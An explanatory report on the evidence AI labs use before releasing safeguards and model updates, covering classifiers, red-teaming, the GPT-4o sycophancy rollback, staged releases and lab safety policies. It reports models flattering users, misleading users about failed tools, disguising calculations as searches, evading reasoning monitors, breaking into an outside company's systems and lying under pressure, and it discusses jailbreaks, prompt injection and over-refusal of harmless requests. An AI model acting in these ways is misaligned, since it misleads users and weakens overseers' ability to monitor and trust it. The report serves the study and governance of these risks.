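# What evidence AI safeguards and AI capabilities need before release

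## What are safeguards, capability features and readiness criteria?

Companies that develop AI models keep changing their products, whether to make them more useful or to prevent harm or make it less likely. Before either kind of change is released, someone has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. Two cases from early 2025 show that this decision can turn out differently. In April, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because the users who tried the update liked it, even though some expert testers had found its behavior slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In February, its competitor Anthropic had presented a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that stopped over 95% of a large set of machine-written attacks. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra computing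 and added refusals limited the filter's practical use.

Anthropic's filter is a safeguard, a measure that stops a model from causing harm or makes harm less likely. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance for testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the narrower term "misuse safeguards" for technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. That term excludes harm that no user asked for. Developers now guard against this too, for example with monitors that check whether a model working on its own has started to act outside its instructions.

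The GPT-4o update is a capability feature, meaning a new model, update or tool that a company releases because it makes the product more useful. A readiness criterion is a test result or judgment that a company must have before it releases a safeguard or a capability feature. Only some tests are criteria. At the time of the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, mostly those about harm by malicious users, while others, such as those on deception, served mainly to track progress.

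The two kinds of change overlap. OpenAI's personality update made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive actions, even though a personality update looks like a pure capability feature. OpenAI later promised to treat personality and behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

Safeguards and capabilities are harder to separate when a model is released with filters. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes in its *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had "made safe for general use", went to the public with classifiers covering cybersecurity and biology, among other subjects. A classifier, or filter, is a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those that look harmful.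 On one test of breaking into software, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Flagged requests generally go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offered no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 did. The classifiers therefore partly determine what the product can do, and adjusting them changes a capability as well as a safeguard.

### The path of one request

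Suppose a biologist asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. The request is dual-use, meaning the same help could contribute to medicine or to a weapon.

The earliest safeguard is to limit what the model knows, long before a user asks the question. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which is called unlearning. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, groups both under "capability limitation" and warns that users can get around them by supplying the missing knowledge with the request or by training the model further. Developers may publish little about this step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's predecessor, describes data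 filtering in a few sentences, which mention personal information and explicit material but not biology.

Another safeguard is trained behavior, such as refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter setting trained into the same model. OpenAI can switch it on in riskier situations to make Astra decline a wider range of dual-use questions.

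Classifiers work alongside the model. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Some designs check the two together, since an answer can look harmless without its question. Probes need the least computation because they use the model's existing internal activity instead of processing its text. Accurate classifiers take a lot of computation and most traffic is harmless, so OpenAI and Anthropic both run a light check on everything and a more careful one on whatever the first check flags. With Astra, a fast classifier determines whether the conversation involves biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model sorts the answer into a threat category and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether the text is harmful. OpenAI gives help with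 a respiratory virus experiment as an example of what this layer restricts, so an ordinary user's request for such help would probably be blocked at this layer.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically and show a notice naming the model that took over, but outside developers receive a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 users retry blocked requests on a weaker model. Anthropic's developer guide distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, although developers' software receives both with the same label. The difference matters for evidence because a company can retrain a classifier without changing the model it guards.

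The last layer reviews accounts, because a series of questions that moves toward producing a virus may reveal misuse that is hard to see in a single question. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and can restrict or ban them. Vetted life-science organizations can apply for a program that allows more dual-use help, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous categories.

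Developers stack these layers hoping that an attacker who gets past one will fail at another. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share a weakness. A score for one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others. For instance, the tests of Astra's trained refusals against hostile prompts don't include the classifiers.

### What the tests measure

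Developers judge a safeguard on three quantities: misses under attack, false positives, and cost.

A miss is a harmful request that the safeguard lets through. Developers report the share of cases a safeguard catches in a fixed test set. The GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so these figures don't estimate how often the system misses harmful requests in everyday use. They also don't measure resistance to a determined attacker, who can rephrase a failed request and try again. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a field. Developers measure resistance to jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which they pay or invite people to break the safeguard, then count the successes or the hours that a success took. They also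 have to define success. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of details as the answer of a model with no safeguards.

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. When the model itself refuses one, this is usually called over-refusal. The false positive rate depends heavily on which requests are counted, because a filter that most of the public never notices can still block a biologist's harmless requests every day. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer system on Anthropic's live traffic in shadow deployment, which records a safeguard's decisions without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, including any that deserved it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, used a test that mixed requests safeguards should refuse with requests they should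 allow. According to OpenAI, Astra with its safeguards on answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, so nearly one in twenty failed to get through. The two systems are different, but the bigger difference is that the first figure is a share of all traffic, while the second covers only the harmless requests in SecureBio's test.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests near the boundary that the company sets its classifier to block even though they are very likely harmless.

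Safeguards require extra computing and can delay users' work. Anthropic's 2025 filter added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for the monitor that tracks Astra's own conduct, but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive work in cybersecurity.

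These quantities trade off. A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent questions. SecureBio's results show a similar pattern between two successive models. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. A better classifier can improve both rates, but it often needs more computing. Readers can therefore learn very little from one figure alone. When Cunningham and colleagues compared two filter designs, they first set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how often attackers got through.

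The evidence for releasing a capability feature usually includes benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of tasks), user preference, and a check that the feature causes no new harm. Companies measure user preference with A/B tests, in which they give different versions to random groups of users and compare the groups' ratings and habits. In practice, checking for new harm means comparing the model with the previous one, which leaves room for judgment. For example, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the final answers in a sample of past conversations. The company forecast that the share of answers breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and decided that this rate was still low enough to meet its standard.

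Preference scores and forecasts of this kind describe typical use, but a safeguard has to work against people who are trying to defeat it. This is probably part of why the evidence for safeguards is less settled. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, starts from the observation that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

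### Where the evidence appears

Most of the public evidence comes in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model at release. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long and covers both capabilities and safeguards. It includes scores in coding and mathematics, trials of how much the model, without its safeguards, could help someone build a weapon, and attempts to break the filters. Anthropic uses the term "risk report" for a broader, regular assessment of all its models and protections together. Its system cards then cover what one new model changes.

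A red-team report describes who attacked a safeguard, what access they had, how long they spent, and which attacks succeeded. It may be published separately, but often the public gets only the developer's summary. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI summarized more than a month of attacks by four private organizations in a few paragraphs of the system card. A post-mortem is written after something has gone wrong. In its post-mortem on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed the checks that the update went through and explained why they failed to catch the problem.

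None of these documents amounts to a decision. A safety case is meant to fill that gap with a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

Outsiders usually see less evidence than the people who decide on a release. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which also contained details that attackers could use. The internal report informed both the recommendation by the company's Safety Advisory Group and the decision to release. Published figures can also change, as when OpenAI corrected the Astra card's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly.

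### Added safeguards and safeguards that a release depends on

Some safeguards are added to a model that people already use. When OpenAI saw how its GPT-4o update was behaving, it first changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. In cases like this, the model stays available whether or not the company adds the safeguard. Waiting for better evidence leaves the existing risk in place, while adding a clumsy filter makes a working product worse.

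Other safeguards are conditions for release. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its safety policy. That level is a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability at which a lab's policy requires stronger safeguards. Because the evidence for Astra's safeguards was weak, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened and tested them.

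This gives a developer a reason to launch with a crude filter, because a very broad one can keep misses low before anyone has worked out how to let harmless requests through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

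A safeguard of this kind still matters when the company revises it. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Fable 5 a narrower biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The model was already in general use, but its original release had relied on the broader filter, so the new one still had to catch harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on such content, but gave no miss rate.

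## What evidence clears a new capability or model update for release?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was fairly routine. In the model's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single candidate and reviewed it.

### OpenAI's release process in May 2025

Candidates went through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts run without real users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model.

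Experts at OpenAI also talked to each candidate model to catch problems that automated tests and user statistics might miss. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, but they also rely on their own taste.

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. These covered harm by malicious users and sensitive questions about suicide or health. Tests for deception and for hallucination, in which a model presents invented facts as true, mainly tracked progress. OpenAI also red-teamed models that might be among the world's most capable and checked them for severe risks such as bioweapons.

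If a candidate still looked promising, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

OpenAI gave no passing threshold for any of these steps. It also had no fixed rule for what to do when their results conflicted, as they did in April.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to please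 users at the expense of honest or useful answers). Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the company chose this version of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

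Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the fault before launch and gave it too little weight. In either case, the release process had no test for sycophancy, so the doubters had no measurement to compare with the A/B results. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

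OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

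OpenAI said that the rollback restored a version with more balanced answers. That version dated from late March and was known internally as GG. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and by Hill and Valentino-DeVries' account these included GG. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. So capability results influenced both the original launch and the choice of which version to restore.

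### What an A/B test can detect

A/B tests are good at measuring common effects that appear quickly. If 50,000 people each compare two versions and 52% choose the new one, the preference is almost certainly real.

Trials on a limited number of users are much worse at finding rare harm than common harm. Suppose a new version causes a mental health crisis in 1 user out of 100,000, and the company tries it on 50,000 people. The expected number of cases is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 61%. Even if a case did occur, nobody could tell it apart from the crises that happen anyway. Among 500 million users, the same version would harm about 5,000 people.

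Finding no cases doesn't rule out much either. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* people finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 50,000 people that is 6 in 100,000, or 30,000 people among 500 million. The company would need about 300,000 users in the test to have a 95% chance of including even one case at the original rate.

A staged rollout, in which a company gives a new version to a growing share of its users, can partly make up for this. At 1% of 500 million users, the expected number of cases is 50. That might be enough to notice, provided someone is looking for them and the company waits before the next stage, but those 50 people will already have been harmed. OpenAI's April rollout went from its first users to everyone in about a day, and most of the monitoring came afterward.

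The GPT-4o failure, however, came from the A/B test's metrics rather than its sample size. The flattery was common enough for users to notice over a weekend, but the metrics counted its effects as success, because people who enjoy flattery press thumbs-up and come back the next day. A larger test with the same metrics would have favored HH with even greater statistical confidence.

Some harms fall between these two cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. At that rate, a company that searched for such signs in a group of 50,000 users would find them in about 35 people. If a new version raised the rate by half, a second group of the same size would have about 52, but chance alone produces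 a gap that large roughly one time in fifteen.

Detecting harm that develops slowly requires a longer study. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run one before the April update, following 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Still, it casts doubt on treating more frequent use as a good sign when deciding whether to release an update. A study of 981 people is also far too small to detect a harm that affects 1 in 100,000, so finding rare harms still requires a larger study.

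### What OpenAI changed afterward

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its May 2 post-mortem went further, promising to block launches over behavior problems, add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try a model before launch "in some cases."

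The promise of sycophancy tests is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, reports their results. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the GPT-5 model that handles most questions scored 0.052, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI was thus using A/B tests to measure a specific fault as well as preference. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. A model trained on one measure of sycophancy may improve more on similar measures than in general, so the true improvement could be smaller.

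In the same card, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and distress were still hard to measure. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. By then OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's desired behavior.

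It is harder to establish whether OpenAI now blocks launches over behavior, because companies rarely announce launches they stopped. OpenAI released GPT-5 even though its main model did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on tests of threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI said that another of its models had a similar hate speech score, that reviewers had judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity, and that it would work on both. Staff therefore weighed significant drops in safety scores, which did not automatically block the launch.

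The evidence of a blocking test is clearer in 2026. Before employees could use GPT-6 Astra, the model had to pass what OpenAI calls blocking alignment evaluations, which test whether the model itself behaves as intended. But OpenAI introduced this requirement because of Astra's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to act alone, so it isn't direct evidence that the company would delay a chatbot for flattering people.

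Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other things.

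### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI had also promised better offline evaluations. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) further explains the method behind the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. The past conversations come from users who allow this use of their data, and OpenAI removes identifying information. An automated grader then checks the candidate's rewritten answers for particular faults. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

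OpenAI had been using difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, for its system cards and launch decisions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared these prompts with replayed ordinary conversations in 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 cases, about as often as chance, while the replayed conversations did so in 12. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding out how a model fails under stress, but a better score on them is weak evidence that users will see fewer failures.

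Replay also has large errors. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and they expect to be able to reduce these differences.

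OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also replays only one answer at a time, so it could detect flattery in a single reply but can't show whether a user comes to depend on that flattery over several weeks.

### Agents, browsing and staged releases

Agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, need different evidence because their actions, as well as their answers, can do harm. When testing GPT-5, OpenAI disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, then counted how often the model misled the user about the problem. GPT-5's reasoning model did so in 11% of cases, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

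By September 2026, Astra resisted 99.79% of such hidden instructions in OpenAI's automated tests, so about one attempt in 480 succeeded. That is close to perfect for a chatbot that opens a few pages, but an agent that reads web pages all day could encounter far more attempts. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the model's system card. It described dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities. Evidence about the underlying model carries over to a product like this, but some of the risk comes from how long the agent runs and what it can access.

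OpenAI also released Astra in stages within the company. After the blocking tests, it restricted use for a period before letting more employees use Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Other results were worse than Sol's. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehavior, and it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI disclosed these results and released Astra anyway, noting that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

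According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company released its new model gradually, sending a growing share of its traffic to early builds from November 1 to 14, 2025, without announcing it. In blind comparisons on that traffic, users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. xAI also cited the model's first place on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on blind votes, and its high scores for emotional intelligence and creative writing.

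xAI published the safety results in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on November 17, the day of the official launch. On a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, the previous model, Grok 4, went along with the user in 7% of cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 19% or 23%, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. Its rate of lying under pressure also rose, from 43% to 49% or 46%. xAI wrote that training against sycophancy had reduced it. That may well be true compared with the same model before that training, but Grok 4.1 was still about three times as sycophantic as Grok 4.

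As with HH, users preferred a model that was more inclined to agree with them. Two cases can't establish that its agreeableness was the reason, and agreeing with a factual error is different from praising a bad business idea. Still, xAI had a sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked in April, and the model did clearly worse on it. xAI launched the model anyway, so the test doesn't seem to have been a readiness criterion.

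### Late and thin model cards

Outsiders can weigh such evidence only if a company publishes it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in March 2025 and said that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, at the time. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the model had been tested before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune. A longer report apparently followed in late June.

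In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). At an international summit in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. It did not say in that reply whether the testers had the model before the public did.

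OpenAI and Meta also released systems that year with little or no safety documentation. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its agent for online research, weeks after releasing it. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.

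Because the card was late, people had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the test results, though the tests themselves may have been on time, as Google said they were. The exceptions also depended on labels that the companies chose. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", although anyone could use it, and OpenAI didn't count GPT-4.1 as "frontier" because the company had stronger models. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline.

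Even with a timely, detailed card, outsiders depend on the developer's own measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence often comes from private conversations, which labs usually can't share. The company also tried its replay method on 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outside researchers could therefore make a rough forecast, but to do so before release they would need the developer to give them access to the model.

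## What do the labs' own safety policies demand of safeguards?

Companies make most launch decisions case by case, but the large labs have published rules in advance for a few extreme dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons. Anthropic issued the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve of these policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. The policies differ more on how good the safeguards must be at each threshold, who judges them, and what happens if they fall short.

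### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI judged Astra under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was rewriting as of August 2026. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in three fields and sets two thresholds in each.

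| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
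| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Under its safety policy, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing a model rated High in biology. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model's own misbehavior before using the model widely inside the company. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only security controls, such as protection against theft. If a model is rated Critical, safeguards must be in place even during development.

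OpenAI collects the evidence in a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how well the protections work. The Decoder reported that OpenAI uses both to decide whether to approve a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, so everyone with a formal say works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

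The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, or OpenAI may not release the model. The framework doesn't define this phrase with a number, such as a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of hours of red-teaming. OpenAI said the 2025 revision brought stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that the safeguards sections don't state how confident OpenAI has to be, so the framework "isn’t much of a commitment". The critic did find the new version better organized and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. OpenAI and the critic may both be right, because a company can explain in detail what kinds of safeguards it expects without committing to how well any of them must perform.

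On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough, but the 2025 text does not specify them.

OpenAI paused some training, including work on Astra and its successors, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The pause came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI used the time to strengthen how it isolates and monitors its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

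OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, so it decided which safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model while preparing to release one. Astra's safeguards may still have been good enough, but OpenAI had no standard set before the project to judge them by.

### The ASL-3 protections of May 2025

Anthropic faced a similar problem a year earlier, and its policy at the time was stricter. The company had committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached certain capability thresholds needed ASL-3 safeguards.

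Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, and that it was applying the protections as a precaution. It had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help.

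In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. If the test results were ambiguous, Anthropic couldn't make that case, so the stronger safeguards applied by default, as they did for Opus 4. If the policy had instead required proof of danger before stronger safeguards applied, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 with weaker ones.

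ASL-3 consisted of a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse of the released model, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of the model, which would let the thief run it without any filters.

In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of deployment safeguards: access controls that could relax some safeguards for vetted users, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterward, and a rapid response to jailbreaks.

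The 2024 revision of the policy had replaced detailed lists of measures with required outcomes, so Anthropic could choose how to design its safeguards. If the public could use a model, intensive red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. Anthropic also had to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks promptly. For internal use and for trusted customers, a combination of access controls and monitoring was enough.

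These requirements are much more specific than "sufficiently minimize" because they name a kind of attacker and a kind of failure. They still don't define how unlikely "highly unlikely" is, or how many successful answers make a pattern.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3. The standard had already excluded attacks by insiders working for the most capable states, and from May 14 it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but outsiders can't tell how much the deadline for meeting the standard influenced the change.

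### The February 2026 change

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its unilateral commitment to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards. The current version, 3.4 (2026), has been in force since July 8.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. At each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

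The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it commits to itself is widest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that developers have security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, roughly equal to the fourth of the security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Its own commitment is to fund and complete ambitious security research projects, which it could do without reaching the security it recommends.

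Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on all developers, so one company that pauses may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also found that specifying exact safeguards for future models was too rigid.

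Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. He conceded that people could easily have read the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers this the main objection. He argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, so he put less weight than usual on its exact wording. GovAI cautiously disagreed. It thought that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but it expected the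 overall effect to depend on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies respond.

These arguments mostly don't conflict. Anthropic could be right that a lone pause would do little good, and Mowshowitz could be right that the company should have thought of this before making the promise. The harder issue is that Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had forced the company to stop, so nobody knows whether keeping it would have led competitors to hold back too. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless competitors do not, "has not yet arisen".

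Anthropic's old rules barred release if safeguards were inadequate. Under the current rules, Anthropic reports the remaining risk and decides whether the benefits justify it. In April 2026, it clarified that it may still pause whenever it considers this appropriate, which a company can do with or without a policy.

### How Anthropic decides now

The current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons:

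- The lower one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known kinds of weapon.
- The higher one is the ability to replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

The third threshold covers AI systems that have enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research.

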